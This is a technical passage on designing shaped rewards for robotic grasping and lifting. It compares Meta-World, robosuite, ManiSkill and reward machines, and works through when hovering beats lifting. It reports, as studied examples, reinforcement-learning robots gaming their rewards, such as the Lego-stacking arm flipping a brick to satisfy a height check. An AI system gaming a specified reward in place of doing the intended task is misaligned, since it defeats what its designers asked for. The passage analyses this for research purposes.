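The pick-place reward also needs a placing score, P, for how close the object is to its target. P uses the tolerance function with an accepted range of 0 to 5 cm and a margin equal to the object's initial distance from the target. If the object starts 25 cm away and hasn't moved, it is 20 cm outside the range, so q is 0.8 and P is 0.148.

The basic reward at each step is H(G, P). The robot receives an additional 1 + 5P if it has raised the object by more than 1 cm, the midpoint of the gripper is within 2 cm of the object, and the fingers are not completely shut. When the object is within 5 cm of the target, the total reward is 10.

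With the object 25 cm from the target and C = 1, an open gripper earns

H(0.5, 0.148) = 0.074/0.574 = 0.13,

and a closing gripper earns H(1, 0.148), or 0.15. Lifting adds 1 + 5 × 0.148, for a total of about 1.9.

Meta-World's push task, in which the robot slides an object to a target on a tabletop, uses the same kind of grasp score very differently. In the released code, the reward is 2G until the gripper's midpoint comes within 2 cm of the object. From then on it is 4G + 1 + 5P, again provided that the fingers are not completely shut, and it becomes 10 when the object is at the target. The table compares the tasks, using C = 0.1 for a gripper that is still some distance from the object.

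| Situation, object 25 cm from the target until the last row | Pick-place reward per step | Push reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper some way off | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fingers around the object, open | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| Fingers around the object, closing | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| Object raised just over 1 cm | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Object within 5 cm of the target | 10 | 10 |

In pick-place, closing the gripper adds only 0.02 to the reward per step, because a Hamacher product can't exceed the smaller of its two scores and P is small until the object moves. If the object were already close enough to the target for a P of 0.8, closing would raise the reward from 0.44 to 0.80. The closing bonus is thus weakest at the start, when the robot most needs to learn to close. Closing still raises the reward slightly, and once the gripper is closed around the object, a small lift multiplies the reward by about thirteen.

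In the push task, a robot that grips the object and holds it still already earns 57% of the maximum reward. Moving the object to the target is still the best policy, but a robot that often fumbles may earn more by holding still. Suppose a failed attempt to move the object leaves the gripper some way from it for the rest of the episode. Ignoring travel time and discounting, an attempt is worthwhile in pick-place if it succeeds at least about 1% of the time, but in the push task it has to succeed 57% of the time. Holding still could therefore look like the better policy for much longer in the push task. This is calculated from the reward formulas with an invented penalty for failure, and is not an observed result.

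### The scripted reward and its replacement

The caging score belongs to Meta-World's second set of rewards. The first set was the script in which the gripper moves over the object, descends and closes. According to *Reward Functions*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the benchmark, it came from a task that involved carrying an object past a wall. So the script continued after the grasp. *Meta-World+*, a 2025 re-examination of the benchmark, describes how the gripper then had to rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the target and come down.

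In this scripted version, once the gripper had closed within the set distance, the reward function recorded this so that the gripper would stay closed during the later steps. Without that record, a rule that rewards closing only near the table gives the robot no reason to keep holding the object while carrying it. But the record may not be visible in the current state, so the same arrangement of arm and object can earn different rewards depending on whether the closing step has already happened. A value estimate based only on the current state can't represent both cases, so it falls somewhere between the two values. The record also remains after the object slips out, unless the designer adds a check for a drop.

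The designers had four aims for the replacement. First, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, should be able to reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps. Second, the rewards should be "minimally opinionated", so that the robot wouldn't make movements, such as rising to avoid an obstacle, that obviously came from the reward rather than from the definition of success. Third, rewards for different tasks should be on similar scales. Fourth, the reward should not depend on earlier states or hidden variables, so it could not be based on a record that the gripper had closed.

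They found it hard to satisfy the first three perfectly at the same time. According to *Meta-World+*, PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The rewards contain no explicit order of events and little information about avoiding obstacles, but they contain a lot about what the designers call bottleneck states, such as having an object in the gripper. Caging is a compromise of this kind. It specifies where the fingers must be before closing earns a reward, but doesn't require the gripper to approach from above.

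The designers built the rewards to work with PPO and could keep adding conditions to a task's reward until PPO did well enough, so the 90% figure is less impressive than the same result on an independent test. The rewards are still a clear improvement on the first set, which the designers admit could not produce high success on some tasks.

#### The 2025 re-test

The second set of rewards at some point replaced the first without clear documentation, so researchers published comparisons between methods trained on different rewards. *Meta-World+* therefore trained several methods on both sets, with ten random seeds each. The three methods below each learn many tasks at once with one system, and differ in how they share parts of a neural network between tasks. The figures are success rates in percent.

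| Method | 10 tasks, first rewards | 10 tasks, second rewards | 50 tasks, first rewards | 50 tasks, second rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

All three did better with the second rewards. PaCo's success rate was 2.8 times as high on the ten tasks and 3.1 times as high on the fifty. The choice of reward also changes which method looks best. An earlier publication reported success rates on the ten tasks of 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, but the MOORE figure came from the second rewards and the Soft Modularization figure from the first. When both use the second rewards, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead.

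*Meta-World+* attributes the improvement to the scale of the rewards. In pick-place, the first reward ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the second ranges from 0 to 10. A network that estimates values for many tasks learns by reducing its prediction errors. If one task has rewards in the hundreds and another around 1, the task with the larger rewards produces much larger errors and dominates the updates. In the experiments, the value network's error was much lower and success was higher with the second rewards, and the paper describes the connection as likely.

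The two sets of rewards differ in more than their scale, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from dropping the script. Some indirect evidence comes from another experiment in the same paper, which tested methods designed to adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks. One of these, MAML, performed about equally well with both sets. It estimates value with a simple function that it refits directly to each batch of data, which keeps the resulting signals at a moderate size whatever the reward scale. A second method, RL², did much worse with the first set, and unlike MAML it receives the raw rewards as an input to its network. These results would be expected if scale were the main problem. But these methods had modest success rates with either set, so any effect of the rewards' design would be hard to see.

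A more direct test would divide each of the first rewards by a constant, so that all tasks had the same maximum, and then retrain the methods. Scale also seems to matter within a single design. The second set multiplies its scores by 10, which was found to work significantly better with PPO than a maximum of 1 per step.

The re-test gives little evidence about how the caging bonus affects grasping, because its success rates are averaged over all the tasks in the benchmark. Some of these, such as closing doors and drawers, only require the robot to apply force.

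### Other signs of a grasp

A caging score depends on where the fingers are and on the command to close them, so it can reach its maximum without the robot holding anything firmly. Designers can choose from several other signals, but those that give more information about the quality of a grasp generally arrive later in the episode. The false alarms described here are inferred from how each signal works, except where a source describes one.

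#### The object inside a box

The simplest check gives a bonus when the object's centre is inside an imaginary box between the fingers. A simulator can do this with a few comparisons. The box moves with the gripper, so the check works in any orientation.

Lowering an open gripper over the object is enough to trigger the bonus. Also requiring a closing command makes the test stricter, but the fingers might still be sliding off a curved surface or catching only a corner. The result also depends on which point on the object the designer tests. The centre of a long pen can be outside the box between the fingers when the gripper has a good hold on one end, and the centre of a mug can be inside the box before the fingers touch its wall. On a physical robot, a camera error of a centimetre could decide whether the robot gets the bonus.

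*HANDFUL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp with some of its fingers and keep the others free for a later task, has a similar signal. Its grasp reward is the proportion of the selected fingers that are within a set distance of a block. A finger hovering just above the block would count as much as one pressing on it, so the grasp reward is a proximity reward with a threshold. The paper's definition of success is stricter, requiring the hand to lift the block to within 3 cm of a goal location while grasping it.

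#### Contact

Contact sensors, or the contact data in a simulator, can show how many fingers are touching the object. A designer can reward that number at each step or reward an increase in it.

A bonus that rewards only new contacts encourages the robot to tap the cube. If each new contact adds 1 to the reward and losing contact subtracts nothing, a robot that repeatedly touches and releases the cube keeps gaining reward, while one that holds it gains only once. Subtracting 1 for each lost contact removes the gain from tapping, just as an equal penalty for moving away removes the gain from moving back and forth in a reward for progress. Counting the fingers that touch the cube gives a steadier signal than counting contact points. Physics simulators often represent one flat surface resting on another as several contact points, and their number can change from step to step without any change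 in the grip.

Neither version depends on where the fingers touch. Two fingertips pressing on top of the cube produce the same count as two squeezing its sides. If the sensor covers the whole finger, a cube wedged between one finger and the other finger's knuckle also produces that count. Adding a contact reward sharply reduced success in the catching experiments by Shukla and colleagues, so contact is not always a better signal than distance.

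*Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024) penalizes loss of contact so that the robot keeps a grasp it already has. The gripper should hold a peg throughout the task, and the reward falls by 100 when the left and right finger pads are not in contact with it. The other terms, for moving the peg towards a target and lining up the gripper, add up to at most 1.5 per step, so one step without contact outweighs the maximum reward from 66 steps. The penalty strongly discourages dropping the peg, but the robot can avoid it with a light touch as well as with a firm grip.

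#### A motor that stalls

A designer can also give the bonus when the fingers stop partway through closing, or when the motor current rises as they push against something. Neither check needs a camera or a touch sensor, which makes them attractive for real robots.

The fingers can stop early because they have closed on the rim of a tray, jammed against the table, or met friction in the mechanism. Even when they have closed on the right object, they may be pinching it by an edge that will slip out as soon as the arm rises. A sheet of card causes the opposite error, because it leaves such a small gap that a good grasp looks like an empty gripper. The designer also has to wait a few steps before checking, since the fingers are still apart and barely moving just after the command to close.

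For its pick-and-place reward, *FOCUS* counts a grasp when at least one measured contact force exceeds 0.3 and the fingers are less than half open. Each finger can move 4 cm, so the gap between them must be under 4 cm, and a firm grip on a wider object wouldn't count. There is no minimum gap, so a gripper that is completely shut and pressing down on the object could pass while holding nothing. Requiring the fingers to stop short of fully closed would exclude this case but would also reject very thin objects.

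#### Lifting, dropping and waiting

The most convincing evidence of a grasp is that the object leaves the table with the gripper, but height alone can be misleading. *Learning from Guided Play* rewards the height of a block but also checks that the gripper has closed around it, so that the robot can't earn the reward by pushing the block up the sloping edge of the tray.

A *drop test* gives similar information without tracking the object. The robot raises its gripper, opens it over the table or bin, and compares camera images from before and after. If something has appeared below, the gripper must have been holding it. The test works with unfamiliar objects because the software only has to detect a change.

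An object hanging from one finger or stuck to the gripper's surface would pass a drop test as long as it fell when the fingers opened. A grasp that was about to fail would also pass. A moving shadow or another item rolling across the bin could change the image even if the robot had grasped nothing. Because the result comes only after a complete attempt, the test barely helps a robot that hasn't yet learned to reach the object. A designer would more naturally use a drop test to decide whether to give the task reward than as a closing bonus.

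Making the test harder excludes weaker grasps. With the random pushes in Zhang and colleagues' task reward, a grasp that barely held the object's weight would earn less than a secure one. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) uses time instead of force. It trains a hand to move a held object into a target position and orientation, and notes that the object can get there while only loosely supported or held by too few contacts for the hand to keep using it.

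The reward gives 0.5 for each step in which the hand retains the object and keeps it within both tolerances, and another 45 once it has done this for 20 steps in a row. The one-time bonus equals the reward for 90 individual steps, so the total is very small if the object merely passes through the target. But an object resting on the fingers without being squeezed might also stay still for 20 steps, and the paper includes a separate reward term for maintaining the grasp.

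## Joining reach, grasp and lift into one reward

A *staged reward* rises as the robot completes successive parts of a task. For the cube, a designer might give up to 0.1 per step for approaching it, 0.3 for holding it and 1 for keeping it off the table. The distance reward and the closing bonus become stages, so their sizes matter relative to each other and to the reward for lifting.

### What each stage should be worth

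Each stage should give the robot more reward than the one before, or it has no incentive to move on. Moving on also shouldn't take away reward it is already receiving. Suppose the distance reward goes up to 1 and the grasp reward is 0.5. Grasping raises the robot's total from 1 to 1.5 if it keeps the distance reward while it holds the cube, but lowers the total to 0.5 if the grasp reward replaces the distance reward.

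When the reward varies within a stage, it is safest to make the lowest reward in each stage higher than the highest reward in the stage before. Some designers add the stage rewards together, which works as long as completing a later stage doesn't break the condition for an earlier one. Others use only the largest reward whose condition holds, or overwrite one stage's reward with the next.

A reward that joins reaching, grasping and lifting is easy to get wrong when its distance term changes meaning partway through. BEHAVIOR's *grasp_reward*, code for training simulated household robots, gives c × exp(−d) before the grasp, where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the object's centre. After the grasp, it gives a fixed bonus g plus c × exp(−D), where D is the distance from the robot's torso to the object, to encourage the robot to draw the object towards its body. If the hand is 3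 cm from the object's centre and the object is 80 cm from the torso, grasping lowers the distance term from 0.97c to 0.45c, so the robot loses reward by grasping unless g is more than 0.52c. The user sets both c and g, and can avoid the problem at any distance by making g at least as large as c, leaving aside the code's separate penalties for movement and collisions.

robosuite, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, has a neat precaution against a smaller version of this loss. In a task where two arms lift a pot, each arm earns up to 0.5 for approaching its handle, and exactly 0.5 whenever it grips the handle. A good grip that leaves the gripper's reference point slightly off the handle's centre therefore costs nothing.

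### The Lego-stacking study

Popov and colleagues tested staged rewards in 2017 on the brick-stacking task on which sparse reward failed. A simulated robot with six arm joints and three finger joints had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. Its arm began each episode in a random configuration. Sixteen simulated robots collected data in parallel, and the researchers trained ten agents per condition, each with different initial network parameters. After every 30 training episodes, they tested each agent over ten episodes.

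They built their rewards from five components.

| Component | When the robot earns it | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1 |
| Smooth reach | Rises as the fingertip point nears the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
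| Smooth carry | Rises as the held brick nears its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The robot gets no bonus for closing its fingers, so it has to discover that closing them leads to the grasp reward, which depends only on the brick's height.

#### Where each reward stalled

The researchers compared four combinations, always starting with both bricks on the table.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
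| Stack only (sparse) | No progress |
| Grasp and stack | Learned to grasp, but very slowly |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| All five components | Learned the whole task |

Adding a reward for a stage helped the robot reach that stage, but it then faced a similar exploration problem at the next one. With rewards for reach, grasp and stack, a robot that has lifted the brick earns 0.25 per step wherever it carries the brick. The reward does not change again until the robot has moved the brick over, lined it up and pressed it down. The smooth carrying component adds feedback during this stretch by raising the reward as the brick gets closer to its place.

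The last combination also smoothed the reward for approaching the first brick, so the comparison doesn't strictly isolate the carrying component. But the carrying component is the likelier cause, because the robot could already grasp without the smooth approach reward and lacked an incentive to carry the brick anywhere.

The reward also has to discourage the robot from stopping before it stacks the bricks. Reaching alone can earn at most 150 × 0.125 = 18.75 in an episode, and holding the brick at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5. Even a robot that held the brick right beside its target position for the whole episode would earn no more than 75. According to Popov and colleagues, policies with an average return above 100 could stack reliably from different starting positions. To pass 100, the robot has to stack the bricks early enough that they stay together for more than 50 of the 150 steps.

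By combining all these methods, the researchers trained reliable stacking policies from scratch in under ten million steps. At 50 milliseconds a step, that is up to 139 hours of arm time, or just under nine hours when split across sixteen arms.

#### Three failures

While designing the components, the researchers ran into three unexpected behaviours, which they describe in a sentence and show on video.

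In one case, the reach and grasp rewards led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Any hold that gets the brick 3 cm off the table earns the same 0.25, even if a finger covers the underside that has to fit onto the other brick. Once the robot has learned to stack, the value function can assign higher values to better grasps, because they lead to the reward of 1. Before then, useful and useless grasps earn the same reward, so the robot may settle on a useless one.

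In another case, the robot picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasp reward would stop before the stacking reward began. This breaks the rule that moving to the next stage shouldn't reduce the reward. The gap may last only a few steps, and a robot that had learned what reward follows would cross it. If the gap lasts five steps, the robot loses 1.25 in reward, but each step with the bricks stacked then earns 0.75 more than holding did, so it is ahead again after two steps. But a robot that has never stacked a brick has no data on the later reward, only on the reward disappearing when it lowers the brick.

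In the third and best-known failure, the robot flipped the brick over because the grasp reward measured the brick's height from the wrong reference point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, retold this as an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the specified reward while failing the intended task. In their account, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the height of the brick without any lifting. A reference point at the brick's centre would end up at about the same height as before.

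The 2017 paper calls this a grasping reward and doesn't say which face of the brick is used to measure height. Krakovna and colleagues present it as a reward for the stacking task, with the added condition that the robot is not touching the brick. That condition would make sense for checking that the robot had put the brick down on something, but would be strange in a grasping reward. Both accounts attribute the problem to a height measurement that the robot could raise by flipping the brick. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

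#### Starting partway through the task

The researchers also tried to make the task easier to explore by changing how episodes began. In the simpler version, some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper. This improved results for every reward except the sparse one. With only the grasp and stack rewards, some agents learned the whole task, which none had done when every episode started with the brick on the table. With all five components, learning became faster and more reliable.

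Sparse reward still produced no learning. This is a little surprising because the same researchers had used sparse reward alone to train an arm to stack a brick that started in its hand, and the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps. Perhaps the robot learned to stack a brick it was given but too rarely picked one up by chance to learn to combine the two skills.

In a finer-grained version, a previously trained controller ran for a random number of steps, up to the number it usually needed to finish, and then the learning robot took over, so it practised from every point along a successful attempt. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, while test episodes kept the full 150. With only the sparse reward for stacking, all the agents learned a reliable policy within a million steps, which would take sixteen arms less than an hour.

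This took at most a tenth of the ten million steps quoted for learning from scratch, and the robot's own training used no proximity reward. But it needed either a controller that could already do the task or a person to demonstrate it. If shaping is the only way to get that controller, starting from its states still requires designing a shaping reward, but at an earlier stage.

In the final tests, the trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Separate policies succeeded at grasping alone in 99.2% of trials and at stacking a brick already in the hand in 98.2%. If success at the two halves were independent, those figures would give 97.4% for the whole task. The small shortfall might come from grasps that are good enough for lifting but awkward for stacking, but it is hard to be sure because each task had different policies.

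All of this took place in simulation. The researchers say early experiments on the physical arm showed similar performance and learning speed, but they don't report the arm's success rates for stacking.

### Stage weights in current simulators

Popular simulators include ready-made staged rewards, and many researchers use them instead of designing their own. In robosuite's Lift task, the robot earns up to 1 for reaching a cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it, for a maximum total of 2.25. The Stack task instead uses the largest of three values: up to 0.5 for reaching and grasping combined, up to 1.5 for lifting the cube and aligning it over another combined, and 2 for stacking. PickPlace, in which the robot moves an object to a bin, also uses the largest value, with up to 0.1 for reaching, 0.35 for grasping, up to 0.5 for lifting, up to 0.7 for hovering near the bin and 1 for placing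 the object.

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* adds its reward terms together. The robot earns up to 1 for reaching the cube, 1 for grasping it, and up to 1 for bringing it to the goal, but only while holding it. Once the cube is at the goal, the robot earns a little more for slowing down. When the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the arm is nearly still, the task counts as a success and the total reward is set to 5.

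The stacking task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* overwrites the reward at each stage. The reward is up to 2 for reaching, 4 to 5 while the robot holds the cube, 6 to 7 once the cube is on top of the other one, and 8 on success. The lowest reward in each later stage is therefore higher than the highest reward in the stage before it.

The table shows these rewards as percentages of the per-step reward for success. Lift, Stack and PickPlace are robosuite tasks, and PickCube and StackCube are ManiSkill tasks. In the second column, the ManiSkill cubes are still 20 cm from their targets.

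| Task | At the object, not holding it | Holding it, not yet moved | Most the robot can keep earning without finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego stacking (2017), all components | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Lift | 44% | 56% | 56% |
| Stack | 12.5% | 25% | 75% |
| PickPlace | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| PickCube | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| StackCube | 25% | 53% | 84% |

The Stack task rewards reaching, holding and finishing in the same proportions as the Lego study, but gives a larger reward for bringing the cube into position. In Lift, hovering beside the cube earns 44% of the maximum, more than three times the share in Stack. Both rewards increase at every stage, but a robot that grasps poorly has much less to gain from attempting a grasp in Lift than in Stack.

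MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, a similar lifting task, gives at most 1.5 for approaching the cube and 30 for lifting it, so a successful lift multiplies the reward by about 20, compared with 2.25 in robosuite. The robot earns the lifting reward only while the cube is more than 4 cm high and the end of the arm is within 5 cm of it, so it can't earn the reward by knocking the cube into the air unless the arm stays close.

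A large final reward makes it worthwhile to attempt a lift that usually fails, but it doesn't help a robot achieve its first successful lift. The Lego robots with reach, grasp and stack rewards could gain four times as much by stacking as by holding, but they never learned to stack. Whatever their size, the intermediate rewards have to be close enough together for the robot to get from one to the next by random movement.

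#### Letting go

A staged reward is most likely to penalise progress in tasks that end with the robot releasing the object. In PickPlace, the rewards for grasping, lifting and hovering all require the robot to be holding the object. When it lets go above the bin, its reward falls from 0.7 to at most 0.1 until the object lands. A fall of 10 cm takes about 0.14 seconds, or three steps at robosuite's default rate of 20 per second. The robot loses at least 1.8 during the fall and then gains 0.3 per step over hovering, so it recovers the loss in six or seven steps. This loss is trivial in the default episode of 1,000 steps if the robot usually hits the bin, but the same kind of gap stopped the Lego robot from stacking.

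ManiSkill's stacking reward closes the gap by counting the cube as on top of the other one whether or not the robot still holds it, so the reward reaches the range from 6 to 7 before the robot releases anything. Within that range, part of the reward depends on how far the fingers have opened. A robot that holds a 4 cm cube motionless in place, with a gripper that opens to 8 cm, earns 6.75. Letting go raises the reward, which reaches 8 once the released cube is still. The robot could earn 84% of the maximum by never letting go, so the incentive to release the cube is consistent but fairly small.

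robosuite handles release by ranking the stages in a task where one arm passes a hammer to another. The reward is 1.25 at most when the first arm holds the hammer near the second, 1.5 when both arms grip it and 2 when only the second arm does. Letting go at the right moment is therefore a promotion, while dropping the hammer loses nearly everything.

### Reward machines

These staged rewards calculate the stage from the current situation, which isn't always possible. If the robot has to press a button and then pick up the cube, the scene may look the same before and after the press. The hidden record in Meta-World's first set of rewards could cause the same difficulty.

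A *reward machine* explicitly tracks which of a short list of stages the task is in, such as "cube on table", "cube in hand" or "cube at goal". Detectors turn the situation into true-or-false facts, and a table of rules determines which facts move the machine from one stage to another. Each move has a reward. The policy can receive the current stage as an input along with the camera image or joint positions, so the memory is no longer hidden from it.

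#### The 2021 vision experiments

In 2021, Camacho, Varley and colleagues tested this in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, using a simulated arm that saw its workspace from above. Each action was a complete pick or place at a chosen pixel, so the robot had to learn what to do next and where, but not how to approach an object or close its fingers. They built the reward machines from demonstrations, using hand-written detectors for facts such as whether the gripper was holding a block.

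One method gives each stage a score of γ raised to the number of stages remaining, so the score rises as the goal gets nearer. The reward for an action is γ times the new stage's score, minus the old stage's score. This is a potential-based reward, a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. For stacking one block on another with γ = 0.7, the scores are 0.49 with both blocks on the table, 0.7 with one in the gripper and 1 when they are stacked.

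| Move | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 | 0 |
| Fail to pick one up | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 | −0.147 |
| Stack the block | 0.7 × 1 − 0.7 | 0 |
| Keep holding it | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7 | −0.21 |
| Put it back on the table | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.7 | −0.357 |

The reward is zero for progress and negative for everything else. A robot therefore can't gain reward by holding the block, which gave the Lego robot up to 37.5 per episode, or by dropping the block and picking it up again. The best possible return from any stage is 0, and the researchers argue that keeping values near zero makes large networks easier to train.

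Camacho and colleagues compared four versions of the same learning algorithm, all trained with demonstrations: sparse reward alone, sparse reward with the stage as an input, the stage reward alone, and the stage reward with the stage as an input. With two identical red blocks, the last version did much better than the others. The version with only the stage reward often confused picking with placing, even though the image contained enough information to choose correctly.

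The network's value estimates show how this happened. With both blocks on the table, picking should be worth 0.147 more than placing. The combined version estimated a difference of 0.131, while the version without the stage as an input estimated only 0.017. Both versions had learned to aim at a block, but the one without the stage input had barely learned that the number of blocks on the table determines which action to take.

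The researchers then made the stage easier to see. The version with only the stage reward succeeded when the task was to stack a small block on a big one. With the simulator changing the blocks' colour whenever the gripper was holding something, that version learned as well as the combined version did. This is convincing evidence that the network had been failing to recognise the stage, since the colour change gave it that information in a different form without changing the reward.

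On a longer task, placing three coloured blocks in their own bins, the advantage depended on combining the stage input with the stage reward. The version with both learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps. The version with only the stage reward needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and the version with the stage input and a sparse reward never learned a good policy.

A reward machine can be no more reliable than its detectors. If the detector for "brick in hand" measured the height of the brick's bottom face, flipping the brick would move the machine to the next stage, in the same way that flipping it earned the Lego robot its grasp reward. The policy would then also receive false information about the stage.

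#### Machines written by foundation models

Writing the stages, rules and detectors by hand takes expertise, so recent work uses *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that can produce text and code, to write them. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a task description and an image of the environment. The model wrote the machine, Python code to detect the relevant events, and a plain-language instruction for each stage. A second model critiqued the result over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct it.

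The policy receives the current instruction as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar instructions, such as picking up a blue key and picking up a red key, have similar numbers, so the policy can reuse what it learned for one stage in another. In tests on small grid-based puzzles, the researchers trained one policy on up to ten tasks at once. The policy performed poorly with only the instructions, and the machine's rewards alone gave it no information about its current subtask. Performance stayed high with ten tasks only when the policy received both, which agrees with the 2021 result in a very different setting.

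The robotics evidence is more limited. On most of the Meta-World manipulation tasks tested, robots trained with the generated machines succeeded more often than robots trained with sparse reward, averaged over three random seeds. Sparse reward is a weak baseline on tasks that need several correct movements in a row. The result supports the claim that a model can write useful intermediate rewards, but a comparison with Meta-World's hand-written rewards would better test whether the model can replace the designer.

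## When the proxy pays better than the task

A robot may learn to hover beside a cube and never lift it for either of two reasons. In a *changed optimum*, hovering earns a higher return than lifting, so the best policy for the shaped reward fails the task. In a *learning trap*, reliable lifting would earn the highest return, but the robot's early attempts to lift fail so often that it learns to hover instead.

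A robot that hovers near an object without lifting it may have found the behavior the reward favors most, or it may have failed to learn a better-rewarded grasp, and the two look the same on video. In *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, an undated post on an NVIDIA forum, a user put a different robot into a ready-made lifting task and found that it "could only go close but not pick up". The standard arm had learned the task, and the user had checked that the new gripper could clamp, which suggests that the reward still favored lifting. But the user had also removed a reward term and changed where the object started, and the only reply directed the post to another site, so the cause remains unclear.

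When the optimum has changed, the designer has to change the reward, because better training only makes the robot better at hovering. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a reward is misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. In a learning trap, the reward already favours the right behaviour, so more exploration or an easier starting position may be enough.

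### Why hovering can beat a certain lift

Suppose the robot earns b for every step it stays near the object, and a lift ends the episode with a single payment R. Hovering forever is worth

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ),

and lifting at once is worth R. Hovering is the better policy whenever

b/(1 − γ) > R.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is b = 0.01 per step. Typical proximity rewards are far above it. A gripper 2 cm from the cube receives 0.80 per step under 1 − tanh(10d), with d in meters. Hovering there indefinitely gives a discounted return of 80, so the reward for lifting would have to exceed 80 for lifting to be better.

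Considering a single step of delay gives the same limit. A robot that waits one more step gains b and loses (1 − γ)R, because R is discounted once more. If b exceeds that loss, waiting is always worthwhile. The limit is 0.1R for γ = 0.9 and 0.001R for γ = 0.999, so a designer who raises γ to make the robot plan further ahead also makes hovering more attractive.

This derivation assumes that the robot can lift the object at any time, that the lift is instantaneous, and that the episode has no time limit. A slower lift doesn't change the limit on b if the robot keeps earning b during the lift. If it earns nothing during a 40-step lift, the limit on b falls to about 0.0067.

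A time limit can lead the robot to delay the lift. In a 150-step episode, once b exceeds 0.01, the best policy is to hover until just before the end and then lift. Hovering throughout beats an immediate lift only if b is above 0.0128, and even then the late lift is better. The late lift would have a perfect success rate, so only the time it took would show the problem. To plan it, a policy has to receive the remaining time as an input or infer it.

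In Mosbach and Behnke's reward, a bonus of 5,000 ends the episode. If γ were 0.99, a hand would increase its return by delaying the bonus whenever it received more than 50 per step. A hand with every fingertip touching an object on the table receives about 42. A hand holding the object just below the target height could receive up to 65, so in theory it should delay finishing. Their reported success rates don't show whether the hand waited before finishing.

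One way to remove the incentive to hover is to let the episode continue after success and reward every step in which the object stays up. Hovering then earns less than a lift that is certain to succeed, as long as b is smaller than the per-step reward for success. The high intermediate rewards in ManiSkill's cube-stacking task depend on this. If the episode ended at the first successful step, the robot would receive a single reward of 8 for success, but could earn 6.75 at every remaining step by holding the cube in place.

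*HANDFUL* also depends on what happens after success. A hand that keeps its palm near the block and its selected fingers close around it can collect most of the reward from the reaching, grasping and finger-proximity terms. Only the lift term requires it to raise the block.

The designer can also shrink the shaping reward. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps the simulator's success reward and uses the maximum episode length to scale a learned progress signal, so that the signal's total over an episode is comparable to the success reward. In its tests, PPO did at least as well as with the sparse reward alone. A comparable total isn't always safe, though. If the signal is at most 1 before the designer divides it by the episode length, it adds at most 0.0067 per step in a 150-step episode, which is under the limit for γ = 0.99, but as much as 0.02 per step in a 50-step episode, which is over the limit.

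### Why a robot may stop trying to grasp

The hovering calculation left out failure. Suppose now that hovering earns h per step and holding the object earns s per step. An attempt to grasp succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt forfeits all further reward, perhaps because the cube rolls off the table. With N steps left, hovering earns hN and an attempt earns psN on average. Trying is worthwhile only when

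p > h/s.

Popov and colleagues gave their simulated arm 0.125 per step for reaching the brick and 0.25 for raising it. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to lift the brick earns more than hovering only when the chance of success is above 50%. An arm that succeeds one time in ten would average 0.025 per step by trying and 0.125 by hovering. Learning therefore shifts it away from attempts, and it doesn't get the practice it needs to improve. An arm that almost always succeeds earns nearly twice as much by trying as by hovering, so the best policy is still to lift the brick, but that policy is hard to learn. Under the same assumptions, an arm holding the brick would need a 25% chance of success before trying to stack it earned as much as holding it, which would add to the reluctance to stack that Popov and colleagues observed.

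This formula also makes several simplifications. The attempt takes no time, the robot never gets a second one, and holding the object leads to nothing better. The assumption that failure ends everything is the least realistic, since a brick that slips usually stays on the table. If a failure instead costs k steps without reward, after which the robot is back at the object, the condition becomes

p > h(1 − γᵏ)/(s − hγᵏ).

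With the Lego weights and γ = 0.99, a 20-step recovery lowers the break-even chance of success from 50% to 15%, and a 5-step recovery lowers it to 5%. The trap is therefore much weaker when the robot can recover quickly, and a designer can weaken it further without changing the reward, for instance by putting a rim around the table.

The reward weights in ready-made tasks differ widely in how much risk they make worthwhile. In robosuite's Lift task, hovering earns up to 1 and grasping raises that to 1.25. If a failed attempt earns nothing, a grasp that leads no further must succeed 80% of the time to match hovering. MotrixLab's version gives 30 for lifting and at most 1.5 for approaching, so an attempt at a complete lift needs only about a 5% chance of success to break even.

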